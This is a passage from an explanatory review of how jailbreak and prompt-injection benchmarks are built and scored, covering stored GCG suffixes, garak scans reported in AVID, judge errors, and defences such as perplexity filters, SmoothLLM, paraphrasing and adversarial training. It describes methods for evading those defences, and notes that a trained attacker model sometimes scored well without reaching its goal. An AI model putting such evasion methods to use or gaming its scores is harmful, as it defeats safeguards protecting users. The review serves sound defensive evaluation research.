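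To submit an attack, researchers run their prompts through the suite's own evaluation code, then upload the results with the name of the method, its settings and the kind of access it needed. The suite fixes the system prompts and makes each model give its most likely reply instead of sampling one. A public leaderboard ranks the results and shows when each test took place and whether the model ran locally or on a hosted service. Chao and colleagues found that success rates differed by 1 to 3 per cent between local and hosted copies of some models.

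The same judge scores all submissions. Chao and colleagues chose it by comparing six candidate judges on 300 exchanges, most of which three experts had labelled. A search for refusal phrases agreed with the labels in 56.0 per cent of cases, GPT-4 in 90.3 per cent and Llama 3 70B in 90.7 per cent. They chose Llama 3 partly because anyone can keep a copy of its weights, while OpenAI can change or withdraw GPT-4. HarmBench's judge agreed with human labels in 93.2 per cent of cases in its developers' own check, but in only 78.3 per cent in this comparison, largely because it labelled many harmless exchanges as harmful. Scores from the two suites therefore should not appear in the same table.

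An attack may not use the official judge during its search, because it could then exploit the judge's mistakes. The maintainers can also check submissions by hand and flag those with many false successes. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score, so the suite pairs each of its 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. It flags any model or defence that refuses more than 90 per cent of the harmless requests.

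Query counts on the leaderboard should be read with care when an attack starts from stored material. The attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues used an average of two queries per request on Vicuna and 25 on Llama 2, but those figures leave out the work of writing its template and finding its starting suffix. They apply to someone who already has both, while GCG's figure of 256,000 queries per request is for an attack that starts from nothing.

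### Saved strings and saved requests in other tools

PyRIT, Microsoft's toolkit for testing AI systems, treats a saved suffix as a separate component that a tester can attach to any request. *Auxiliary Attacks*, part of its documentation, shows a harmful request sent with and without a GCG suffix optimised on Phi-3-mini, a small open model. The judge checks for refusals and counts any other reply as a success. In the run shown, from December 2025, the target refused both times.

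The text around the example presents the target as Phi-3-mini, but according to the same text, a different model will answer if the user has not entered an address for Phi-3-mini. The code uses the default target, and the output does not name the model that answered, so the result could mean either that the suffix failed on its own source model or that it failed to transfer to another one. The code also sets up the judge with the same defaults as the target, so the same model may have judged its own reply.

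Other tools store requests without attack strings. Promptfoo's *HarmBench Plugin* documents a commercial testing tool that draws requests from HarmBench, five at a time by default. These are plain harmful requests, so refusing them is a much easier test than resisting HarmBench's own attacks, even though both tests carry the HarmBench name. Promptfoo also warns that a fixed dataset cannot replace test cases newly generated by software. The company has an interest in saying this because it offers such tests, but the warning is consistent with the gap between stored cases and new searches in HarmBench's own results.

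### Why testers accept old strings

The most obvious reason to reuse stored attack strings is to save computing time. At Mazeika and colleagues' rate of about 20 minutes per GCG test case on one processor, new searches for HarmBench's 400 text requests would take about five and a half days for each 7-billion-parameter model. Saving this time matters most for routine checks, such as testing each new version of a product before release.

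GCG cannot be run directly on closed models, so HarmBench tests GPT, Claude and Gemini models with GCG cases generated on open models. Dynamic attacks that work through ordinary queries often did better on these closed models. On the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an attack in which another language model rewrote the request after each failure succeeded on 51.5 per cent of the same 200 requests, compared with 45.6 per cent for the stored GCG cases.

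Fixed strings also make a test easier to repeat, because they remove the variation between GCG runs. However, the target model can still change, and nobody can repeat the test if the model is withdrawn. Mazeika and colleagues left out the March 2023 versions of OpenAI's models because OpenAI had not guaranteed that they would remain available after June 2024.

Saved strings also allow different models to face exactly the same attack. But a table of results does not always compare like with like. JailbreakBench reports the following success rates for GCG:

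| Target model | Where the suffixes came from | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | Search on the target | 80% |
| Llama 2 7B | Search on the target | 3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna | 47% |
| GPT-4 | Vicuna | 4% |

Llama 2 and GPT-4 have almost the same rate, but Llama 2 withstood an attack that used its own gradients, while GPT-4 withstood strings made for another model. Llama 2's result is therefore much stronger evidence of resistance. Even if all four models had faced the Vicuna strings, the comparison would have put Vicuna at a disadvantage and favoured the models that resembled it least.

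### Should researchers publish working strings?

Attack strings that help one laboratory repeat another's test can also help someone misuse a model. Before publishing in 2023, Zou and colleagues informed the companies whose closed models they had attacked, and they expected some of their examples to stop working as a result. They argued for publishing the research in full because the technique was simple enough for any determined group to discover. Chao and colleagues observe that researchers have been reluctant to release attack strings, citing Zou and colleagues' paper and another from 2023.

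JailbreakBench also shared its strings and results with leading AI companies first, but then released the whole archive. The main scientific reason was to allow replication. Many papers had reported success rates while withholding the prompts behind them, and some public collections of jailbreaks had gone offline. Without the strings and the models' replies, nobody else can check whether a claimed success was real or apply a better judge to the same replies. At least two other papers used the archive's strings within two months of its first release.

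Chao and colleagues give three reasons to think that the release does little harm. The first is that the code for most attacks is already public, so malicious users can produce their own strings. But only people with the skill and equipment to run a search can do this. Someone with neither can still use a saved suffix, which takes one query instead of 256,000. The same saving makes stored strings attractive to testers.

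Their second reason is that the archive covers a limited set of requests, and that people can find most of the requested information with a search engine. Mazeika and colleagues ran a small test of the search claim on other collections. One of them spent ten minutes searching for each of 20 requests per collection, and found answers for half of those from AdvBench but for none of HarmBench's requests that come with specific background material. These figures are rough because only one person searched. The argument also applies more to the archived answers than to the suffixes, because a suffix that works on many requests can get a model to answer requests that are not in the archive. Huang and colleagues found that even some suffixes made for a single request can do this.

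The third reason is that developers can train models on the strings to make the models more resistant. The evidence that this works is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues note that an earlier experiment with a fixed set of harmful prompts had negative results, and they got better results by continuing to search for strings during training. They argue that releasing data and code helps attackers and defenders improve together, but acknowledge that it may also inform more sophisticated attacks. They removed potentially harmful details from HarmBench's requests before release.

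Published strings can also lose their effect quickly. After JailbreakBench released its archive, the success rate of its GCG strings on GPT models fell to about 5 per cent, probably because of safety patches, according to Chao and colleagues. Nearly all of the fall must have been on GPT-3.5, where the rate had been 47 per cent, because the rate on GPT-4 was already 4 per cent. The archive's popular handwritten jailbreak worked on 90 per cent of requests to Vicuna and on none to either GPT model, and they suspect a patch there too. If they are right, publication prompted a repair, at least against those strings, but outsiders cannot confirm this because a provider can change a model or its filters without announcing it.

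Nobody can patch the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded, so a string that works on one will keep working. But anyone with the weights can run a new search or remove the refusal direction, so a published string gives them little that they could not get otherwise. The string also remains useful for replication, since other researchers can test it on the same weights.

The case against publishing is strongest for strings that work on a current commercial product, because publishing them would help people who could not make their own. Telling the company first reduces that risk, but if the company blocks the strings before publication, other researchers can no longer reproduce the result. With an archived copy of the model's replies, they could still check the judge's verdicts, but not whether the model gave those replies.

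## What does a score on a stored attack set show?

A tester who gets a harmful answer with a stored attack string has found a weakness, but a failed attempt shows only that this string didn't work on this system under the test conditions. For example, one harmful reply disproves the claim that a model always refuses to help with bomb-making, but no number of refusals can prove it, because there are always more strings to try. The documentation for Strands Agents, a toolkit for building and testing AI agents, describes a run without a successful attack as "evidence, not proof".

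A success needs checking too, because the judge may be wrong or the model may answer the same request without the string.

### Four perfect scores

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) collects reports of failures in AI systems, and many of its recent entries come from garak scans. According to AVID (2026), the open model LFM2-24B-A2B passed all 26 prompts in garak's probe of saved GCG suffixes, as did three other open models.

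| Model | Developer | Report | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 | Moonshot AI | AVID, 20 February 2026 | 26 of 26 |
| LFM2-24B-A2B | Liquid AI | AVID, 16 March 2026 | 26 of 26 |
| gemma-3n-E4B-it | Google | AVID, 16 March 2026 | 26 of 26 |
| rnj-1-instruct | Essential AI | AVID, 17 March 2026 | 26 of 26 |

A model's presence in AVID's vulnerability database does not mean that a scan found anything wrong. AVID's *Database* defines a report as an occurrence of a failure, but its "measurement" category requires only data and a metric. All four reports belong to that category, which is why a vulnerability database can contain perfect scores.

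*AVID Announces Integration with garak, a Vulnerability Scanner for LLMs*, by Derczynski, Anderson and Majumdar, describes how testers produce such reports. A tester runs garak, converts its log into a report with a second command, and submits the report through a form. None of these steps requires anyone to read the model's replies. AVID aims to fill more of its database from scanners this way.

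In the four reports, "passed" means that the MitigationBypass detector found a refusal phrase in the reply. garak's list of phrases comes from ChatGPT's refusals in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations also used to train Vicuna. The detector counts a reply with none of these phrases as a hit, meaning a successful attack. By the default rule in garak's *Scan evaluation*, any detector score of 0.5 or higher is a hit. A score of 26 of 26 therefore means that every reply contained a phrase from the list.

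The same models did much worse on other attacks. According to AVID, LFM2 passed only 2 of 9 prompts in another stored set on the day of its perfect score, with the same detector. Those prompts come from TAP, a method in which one language model writes and refines jailbreaks for another. AVID also reports that Gemma 3n passed 5 of 60 prompts in a probe that disguises harmful requests and gets the model to reconstruct them. Some of these failures may be detector errors, but a reader could not have seen any problem from the suffix scores alone. AVID published the bad results along with the good ones, so selective publication probably does not explain the perfect scores.

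### How much can 26 passes rule out?

Suppose that every prompt has the same chance p of success and that the results are independent. The chance that all 26 prompts fail is then (1 − p)²⁶. Setting this to 5 per cent gives an upper bound on p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/26) ≈ 0.109

If the attacks' true success rate were 10.9 per cent, a model would still pass all 26 prompts in one scan out of 20, so 10.9 per cent is the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound. At a true rate of 5 per cent, a model would pass all 26 in about 26 per cent of scans. Under these assumptions, 26 passes are consistent with any success rate from zero to about one in nine.

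The scanner would not show this uncertainty. According to garak's *Reporting*, the scanner calculates confidence intervals only when there are at least 30 results. By default it uses the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed results. If every result is a pass, every new sample will also contain only passes, so a plain bootstrap would give an interval from 0 to 0 per cent however small the test was. To measure the uncertainty of a perfect score, a tester needs the calculation above.

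Even 11 per cent is too optimistic, because the 26 results are not independent. The probe combines 13 suffixes with two requests, and a suffix that fails on one request is more likely to fail on the other. The table shows how much this could change the figure.

| Assumption | Independent trials | Upper bound on success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All results are independent | 26 | 10.9% |
| Each suffix always has the same result on both requests | 13 | 20.6% |
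| The result depends only on the request | 2 | 77.6% |

The truth probably lies between the first and last rows, but a perfect score cannot show where, because the correlation can't be estimated when every result is the same. Huang and colleagues estimated that fewer than 10 per cent of suffixes are strong. If exactly one in ten worked on a particular model, a random set of 13 would contain no working suffix about 25 per cent of the time.

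The reports also count 26 results for 26 prompts, so garak scored only one reply to each. When a model samples its replies, a prompt that works one time in five will fail on a single try 80 per cent of the time. A tester would need 14 replies to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. For this reason garak offers a measure called hit@k, the chance that at least one of k replies to a prompt is a hit. For a prompt with n replies, of which c were hits, the usual estimate is:

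hit@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies from n. With one hit in five replies, hit@1 is 20 per cent, hit@2 is 40 per cent and hit@5 is 100 per cent. The hit@5 figure means only that one of these five replies was a hit. If the true rate is one in five, five new replies would include at least one hit about 67 per cent of the time.

At best, the bound applies to suffixes made in the same way as the 13 in the probe and added to similar requests, however many replies are collected. It does not cover suffixes from a different search or attacks that nobody has invented yet. The probe's two requests are also blatant, and developers have probably trained their models to refuse requests much like them, so the results may not apply to less obvious ones.

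An attacker can choose which strings to try and can try more than 26. If each string in a large collection had an independent 1 per cent chance of working, an attacker who tried 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. A low average success rate can therefore understate the risk when attempts are easy to make.

### When the judge is wrong

A search for refusal phrases can report false hits, such as confused replies, and can miss harmful answers that come with an apology. The four perfect scores are more believable than a mixed score from the same detector, because a scan without hits has no false hits. The detector could still have missed harmful answers that contained a refusal phrase, and a reader would need the replies to check.

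Other AVID reports show how much a score depends on the detector. Each row of the table gives two scores for the same replies. DAN is a well-known handwritten jailbreak.

| Report | Prompts | Passed by the DAN detector | Passed by MitigationBypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVID on gpt-oss-20b | Variants of DAN | 127 of 127 | 67 of 127 |
| AVID on gpt-oss-20b | Stored AutoDAN prompts | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
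| AVID on LFM2-24B-A2B | Stored AutoDAN prompts | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The DAN detector looks for a marker that the jailbreak tells the model to put in its answer. In the first row, none of the 127 replies had the marker, 67 contained a refusal phrase, and 60 had neither. Those 60 could be harmful answers, harmless ones, or refusals worded differently, and the scores don't distinguish between them. A summary that used only the DAN detector would report complete resistance, while one that used only MitigationBypass would report that nearly half the attacks succeeded.

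Even the meaning of a pass can be unclear. The report on the 60 disguised requests sent to Gemma 3n also gives a score from a detector called Prefixes, which Gemma passed only once. According to garak's documentation, a hit on Prefixes means that the reply starts with a refusal, which is the opposite of what a hit on MitigationBypass means. If that is right, 59 replies started with a refusal, yet MitigationBypass found a refusal phrase in only 5. Unless the two detectors use very different lists of phrases, the labels are probably reversed in either the documentation or the detector.

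If testers know how often a judge is wrong, they can correct for it. Let s be the share of real successes that the judge catches, and t the share of real failures that it labels correctly. If p is the true success rate, the judge will on average report:

reported rate = p · s + (1 − p)(1 − t)

Solving for p gives:

p = (reported rate + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

Suppose a judge catches 90 per cent of successes and labels 80 per cent of failures correctly. If it reports 30 hits in 100 replies, the estimated true rate is (0.30 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20), or about 14 per cent, and more than half of the reported hits are probably mistakes. With a perfect score, the risk is that the judge missed some successes. If it catches only half of them, the upper bound on the true rate for 26 independent trials doubles from about 11 to 22 per cent. Garak includes a detector's error rates in its confidence intervals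 when it has them, and otherwise calculates the intervals as if the detector were perfect.

garak's developers measure those error rates on replies that people and language models have labelled. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* describes how they rank detectors by F1, which combines precision (the share of reported hits that are real) and recall (the share of real hits that the detector reports):

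F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Some detectors have no such score, and according to the documentation, F1 may mean little for those that only search for a fixed marker. Precision also depends on how common successes are. If a judge correctly classifies 90 per cent of successes and 90 per cent of failures, then on a test set with 100 of each it reports 100 hits, of which 90 are real, so its precision is 90 per cent. On 1,000 replies with only 20 successes, the same judge reports 116 hits, of which 18 are real, so its precision is about 16 per cent.

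A judge that did well on a balanced test set can therefore give misleading results on a resistant model. This is consistent with the errors Hofer and colleagues found in GPT-5-mini's verdicts.

A reply can also comply without being useful. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) reported that the judges then in common use overstated the success of jailbreaks compared with human judgement. One reason was that jailbreaks that got past a model's safety training often made its answers worse. A better refusal detector does not solve this problem. garak now has a classifier trained on about 19,900 synthetic examples, which should recognise more ways of refusing than a fixed list of phrases, but it still counts a useless reply as a hit if the reply contains no refusal.

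### Why old strings stop working

A stored suffix can stop working because a provider blocks it, because a developer trains a model on it, or because newer models are too different from its source model. The score looks the same in each case, so evaluators usually have to infer the cause.

The best-documented decline is in the success of JailbreakBench's GCG strings against GPT models. The decline was measured, but Chao and colleagues only suspect that a patch caused it. Meade and colleagues could not rule out patches in their own tests of closed models. A patch could be a filter that recognises the published strings, which might not stop even a slightly altered version, or new training that makes the model resist similar strings. A low score on the old strings does not show whether the repair was narrow or broad.

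Strings may also enter training data by accident. garak's public documentation prints all 13 suffixes, each attached to both requests, so software that collects web pages for training could easily pick them up. There is no evidence that this happened with the four models in the AVID reports, and its effect would be hard to predict. The documentation shows the prompts without replies, so a model trained on it would not necessarily learn to refuse them. A model trained on an archive that includes harmful replies could even learn to comply, unless later safety training corrected this.

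Old strings can fail without any patch or contamination. The strings that Hofer and colleagues optimised on Qwen3-4B rarely worked on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, although they were too new for any provider to have blocked or trained on them. The four models that passed garak's probe are much newer than the 2023 paper behind it, and ordinary failure to transfer could explain their scores. The models might also resist suffixes in general. All four ran on Together AI's service, so a filter or system prompt there could also explain the scores.

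New suffixes would help to separate these explanations. A tester could repeat the original search on the same source model. If the new strings worked where the published ones failed, the likely cause would be a block on the published strings. If both failed, the tester could search on the target itself to find out whether it resists suffixes in general or only those from that source. garak's documentation does not name the source model for its 13 suffixes, so nobody can run the first test from the published record.

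### What stored attacks are still good for

A stored set works well as a smoke test, a quick check for gross failures. In HarmBench's tests, a model with no safety training complied with 83 per cent of bare requests. Such a model would be very unlikely to refuse all of 26 harmful prompts. If a company accidentally releases a version without its safety training, or a setting disables a filter, even a small stored set has a good chance of revealing the problem within minutes.

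Stored strings are also suitable for regression tests, which check that a fixed problem has not come back. These tests are about particular strings, so it does not matter that the strings are a poor sample of other attacks. The most useful strings are ones that worked on an earlier version of the same product, because a suffix that has never worked on it provides little information about whether the fix still holds.

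When two versions of a model face the same prompts, the tester should compare the results prompt by prompt. Suppose the old version passes all 26 prompts and the new one passes 20, so that six results have got worse and none has improved. If changes in either direction were equally likely and independent, the chance of all six going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3 per cent. But if the six failures come from three suffixes that each worked on two requests, there may be only three independent changes, in which case the chance rises to 25 per cent. Running the old version again would show how much its results vary between runs.

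Both versions must be tested under the same conditions, but the judge can still give misleading results. If the new version only words its refusals differently, a phrase-matching judge could count them as hits, which would look like a decline in safety. Reading the replies that changed from pass to hit would usually show whether the decline is real, and it takes little time with a set this small.

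Comparing unrelated models is less reliable, because stored strings favour models that differ from their source. garak also compares each model's pass rate with those of a group of reference models, and expresses the difference in standard deviations. If all the reference models pass every prompt, a perfect score is average. garak's maintainers want the group to include recent models, but they acknowledge that frequent changes make it harder to compare runs, since a model's relative score can change even when its replies stay the same.

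When garak combines grades from several tests, it uses the lowest grade instead of an average, so that good results do not hide a serious failure. This suits stored attacks because a model's scores can differ widely between attack sets. LFM2 passed 100 per cent of the suffix prompts and 22 per cent of the TAP prompts, and an average of 61 per cent would misrepresent both results.

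## Do defences that stop stored attacks also stop attackers who adapt?

When a model fails on stored attack strings, its developer can add a defence and run the same strings again. If fewer succeed, the defence works against those strings, but it may rely on features that other attacks don't have. GCG suffixes, for example, are gibberish, depend on exact characters and add nothing to the meaning of a request. Developers have built defences around each of these features, and an attacker who knows the defence can look for a string without the feature it relies on.

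### Filters for improbable text

Perplexity (PPL) measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, using the probability that the model gives each token. For a text of n tokens:

log PPL = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

A perplexity filter rejects any prompt whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold. If a model gives four tokens of ordinary text the probabilities 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, their perplexity is about 4. Four tokens of a suffix with probabilities 0.001, 0.0001, 0.002 and 0.0005 have a perplexity of about 1,800.

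A long prompt can hide a short suffix, because the formula averages over the whole text. Suppose 80 ordinary tokens have an average log-perplexity of 2 and 10 gibberish tokens have an average of 7.5. The average for all 90 is about 2.6, which might pass the filter. A windowed filter avoids this by scoring each short run of tokens separately.

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested both filters on suffixes they had optimised on Vicuna and Guanaco. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any AdvBench request without a suffix, so all of those requests passed. On five open models, at most 1 per cent of prompts with a suffix passed the basic filter, and none passed the windowed one.

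On average, the basic filter also flagged about 6 per cent of ordinary, harmless instructions, and the windowed filter flagged about 9 per cent. If one request in 1,000 carried a suffix, a windowed filter that caught every suffix would raise about 89 false alarms for each real attack. Jain and colleagues therefore suggest sending flagged prompts to a second defence instead of rejecting them.

They also tried to defeat their own filters by adding perplexity to GCG's loss:

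L = (1 − α) L_target + α L_PPL

A larger α produces more readable suffixes, but they jailbreak the model less often. With α at 0.1, nearly all suffixes passed the basic filter and about 20 per cent passed the windowed one. Cutting the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 worked better, with 32 per cent passing the windowed filter and an attack success rate of 52 per cent without a filter. GCG could not reliably find suffixes that were both readable and able to jailbreak the model, which Jain and colleagues took as evidence that adaptive attacks are harder on text than on images. They warned that better search methods might change this.

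An attacker can evade a perplexity filter by writing the jailbreak in ordinary prose instead of using GCG. Such a prompt has ordinary perplexity, so the filter has little to detect. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) describes perplexity filters as good at isolating GCG prompts but less effective against other attacks.

### Random changes and paraphrases

Changing a few characters is often enough to break a suffix. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, built a defence on this weakness. It makes N copies of the whole prompt, randomly changes a set percentage of the characters in each, and sends every copy to the model. A judge labels each reply R as a jailbreak (JB = 1) or not (JB = 0), and the defence takes a vote:

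V = 1 if (1/N) Σⱼ JB(Rⱼ) > ½, and V = 0 otherwise

It then returns one of the replies that agree with the majority. Without the defence, GCG suffixes succeeded on 98 per cent of requests to Vicuna and about 51 per cent of those to Llama 2. With more than six copies and random character swaps, both rates fell below 1 per cent. Even two copies cut the rate on Vicuna to 13.9 per cent.

The vote strengthens whatever tendency the individual copies have. The table shows this for ten copies, assuming that each succeeds or fails independently.

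| Chance that one altered copy still jailbreaks the model | Chance that the attack wins the vote |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6% |
| 60% | 63% |
| 90% | 99.8% |

A fragile suffix therefore almost never gets through, while a prompt that usually survives a few changed characters gets through more often than it would on a single altered copy. Robey and colleagues calculate a guaranteed level of protection only for "k-unstable" suffixes, which fail whenever k or more of their characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) proposes a probabilistic version of the guarantee. Neither guarantee covers a fluent prompt that stays readable after the changes.

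Robey and colleagues tested defences against PAIR, which, like TAP, uses one language model to write jailbreaks in ordinary prose against another. SmoothLLM roughly halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, but cut the rate on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29. Across four models, it reduced PAIR's success by 60 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for a perplexity filter. Both defences reduced GCG's success to nearly zero.

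The SmoothLLM paper also tests an adaptive version of GCG. The search cannot calculate gradients through SmoothLLM's random changes, so the suffixes were optimised against a similar defence that does have gradients and then tried on SmoothLLM. They did no better than ordinary suffixes, but they may have failed because the substitute defence was a poor match. The test also covered only suffixes.

Random changes to a prompt also make the model's normal answers worse. On PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects, one setting of SmoothLLM lowered Llama 2's score from 76.7 to 70.3 per cent. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) argues that changing characters lowers ordinary performance too much for the protection it provides, and favours changes that preserve meaning.

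Paraphrasing is one such change. Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT reword each prompt before the target model received it. The rewording usually dropped the suffix and kept the request.

| Target model | Request alone | With suffix | With suffix, after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 5% | 79% | 5% |
| Guanaco 7B | 31% | 96% | 33% |
| Alpaca 7B | 95% | 96% | 88% |

Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It helped little with Alpaca, which answered most harmful requests even without the suffix. A jailbreak that works through its meaning, such as a role play, should often survive paraphrasing, since a faithful paraphrase keeps the meaning. Jain and colleagues also showed that an attacker with the paraphrasing model's weights could find an input that made it reproduce a gibberish string exactly. They expect this to be much harder when the attacker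 doesn't know which model is used.

### Training on a fixed list or a changing one

Developers can also train the model itself to refuse attacks. The simplest approach uses a fixed list of attack prompts, each paired with a refusal. Jain and colleagues tried this with human-written prompts, which made up a fifth of the training data in the runs they reported. GCG suffixes still succeeded 95 to 96 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence against the method because the training had barely taught the models to refuse. Even without a suffix, they still answered at least 89 per cent of harmful requests.

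Mazeika and colleagues used a list that changed during training. Their method, R2D2, starts with a pool of 180 attack strings. At each of 500 training steps, it picks eight strings, improves them with five steps of GCG against the current version of the model, and then trains the model on the results. Two of the losses are:

L_away = −log(1 − p(t | x))

L_toward = −log p(refusal | x)

Here x is the attack prompt and t is the affirmative opening that GCG optimises for. Lowering these losses makes that opening less likely and a refusal more likely. A third loss, on ordinary conversations, preserves the model's usefulness. R2D2 also restarts a fifth of the pool every 50 steps to keep the attacks varied.

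R2D2 is practical because it keeps its attack strings between training steps. Running eight new GCG searches at each of the 500 steps, at 20 minutes per search, would take over 1,300 processor-hours. R2D2 took 128 processor-hours (16 hours on eight processors).

GCG succeeded on 5.9 per cent of requests to the model trained with R2D2, compared with 31.8 per cent for Llama-2-7B-Chat. This gap does not measure the effect of R2D2, because the two models differ in other ways. Zephyr is a closer comparison. Its developers used the same base model and a similar training recipe, but did not train it against attacks. New GCG searches succeeded on Zephyr 90.5 per cent of the time.

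R2D2 was more robust than Zephyr against every attack in the study, but its advantage was smaller against PAIR, TAP and other attacks unlike GCG. GCG also had difficulty reaching a low loss on R2D2. This could mean few working suffixes exist, or that training made the model unlikely to produce the specific opening GCG optimises for. A search with another objective, such as the looser one Yang and colleagues used, would help distinguish these explanations.

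In a later study, *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had the much narrower goal of stopping a model from giving detailed help with making a bomb. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a large fixed list of 3,725 HarmBench attacks paired with refusals, mixed with ordinary data. People judged the replies against a strict standard. The table compares the original model with three trained versions, labelled by the share of attacks in their training data.

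| Attack | Original | 11% attacks | 15% attacks | 16% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 321 stored jailbreaks | 4.36% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 0.38% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One handwritten prompt | 100% | 10% | 50% | 60% |
| New random search for suffixes | 100% | 97% | 51% | 0% |

All three versions had a perfect score on the stored jailbreaks but failed on the handwritten prompt. Two also failed on suffixes from a new search, and the third gave one borderline answer. The perfect scores are unsurprising, since the training attacks and many of the test attacks came from HarmBench. The researchers scored only ten replies per model to the handwritten prompt, so the apparent increase from 10 to 60 per cent with more training may be due to chance.

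The models' normal safety training can also make an old attack useless while leaving others effective. GPT-4o resisted all 321 stored jailbreaks but failed on all ten replies to a version of the handwritten prompt. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) found that jailbreaks based on fixed personas worked less often on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 than plain harmful requests did, probably because the developers had trained the models against such personas.

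Stored attacks can still find problems that adaptive attacks miss. Wang and colleagues built a classifier that checked whole conversations, and it withstood their PAIR, prompt-injection and random-search attacks. But one human-written jailbreak among the 321 stored ones got past it consistently.

Researchers who work on images learned similar lessons earlier. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that some defences disrupted the gradients that attackers used but did not remove the underlying weakness. In 2020 tests of a new group of defences, most did not make classifiers any more robust once attackers adapted. Training against newly optimised alterations protected classifiers for longer, but only against the kinds of alteration covered in training.

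### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Attack success rates had originally been reported as near zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

The study mainly covers prompt injection, the kind of attack that Hofer and colleagues used against agents. Only two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks. The researchers used GCG only against RPO, because they consider gradient searches on text unreliable. The results are therefore better evidence about fixed tests in general than about suffixes.

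For most of the prompt-injection tests, a language model proposed attack texts, received feedback on how they had done, and revised them. It had up to 800 queries for each of 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a test environment in which agents handle messages, travel bookings and office work. The table compares this search with AgentDojo's standard fixed attack on two models from 2025. The defences work in different ways:

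- Spotlighting marks off text with special symbols.
- Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor and PIGuard are detectors that classify text as safe or unsafe.
- MELON runs the agent a second time on a harmless task and checks whether it takes the same actions.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, GPT-5 Mini | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini |
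|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The problem is clearest in the GPT-5 Mini columns. The fixed attack never worked on this model, with or without a defence, so it could not be used to tell whether any defence helped. A developer who tested only the defended version might have wrongly credited the defence with stopping every attack. Yet the adaptive search succeeded against the undefended model in 75 per cent of scenarios.

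The defences in the table were not equally weak. Spotlighting lowered the adaptive success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75 to 47 per cent, and with 80 scenarios a drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance. This conflicts with the paper's statement that prompt-based defences offer no improvement over the undefended model. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to raise the rates on GPT-5 Mini, but they did not test this.

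PIGuard was the most resistant defence on Gemini, but the agent completed only 39 per cent of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74 per cent without it. A detector that flags more text will stop more attacks, so a comparison of detectors has to include how much useful work each one prevents.

The other five defences did no better:

| Defence | What it does | Result of the adaptive attack |
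|---|---|---|
| RPO | Adds an optimised instruction to the prompt | 96% success with GCG, 98% with a trained attacker model |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% success |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Success in every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% success, compared with the 2% first reported |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret key | Bypassed in every case, with over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |

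For StruQ, Data Sentinel and the two jailbreak defences, the researchers trained a language model as the attacker. It ran 32 sessions of five attempts on each task and learned from its scores. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand because the model had sometimes found ways to score well without achieving the attack's goal. Success rates are not comparable across all 12 defences because the tasks and measures differ.

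The result for Circuit Breakers has some independent support. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that Schwinn and Geisler had reached a 100 per cent attack success rate on both released models after making three changes to an attack from the original evaluation. Their attack alters the model's internal representation of the input instead of the text, so it requires access to the model's weights.

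People can also adapt, often without any special access. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues reported that people jailbroke defended models on more than 70 per cent of HarmBench requests in multi-turn conversations. Automated single-message attacks succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time against the same defences. The human attacks also used more turns, so the comparison does not show how much human skill contributed.

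In Nasr and colleagues' own human test, which used single planted texts, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75 per cent. Much of the group's perfect result therefore came from having many people try, just as a set of strings succeeds more often than a single string.

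### How strong should the test attacker be?

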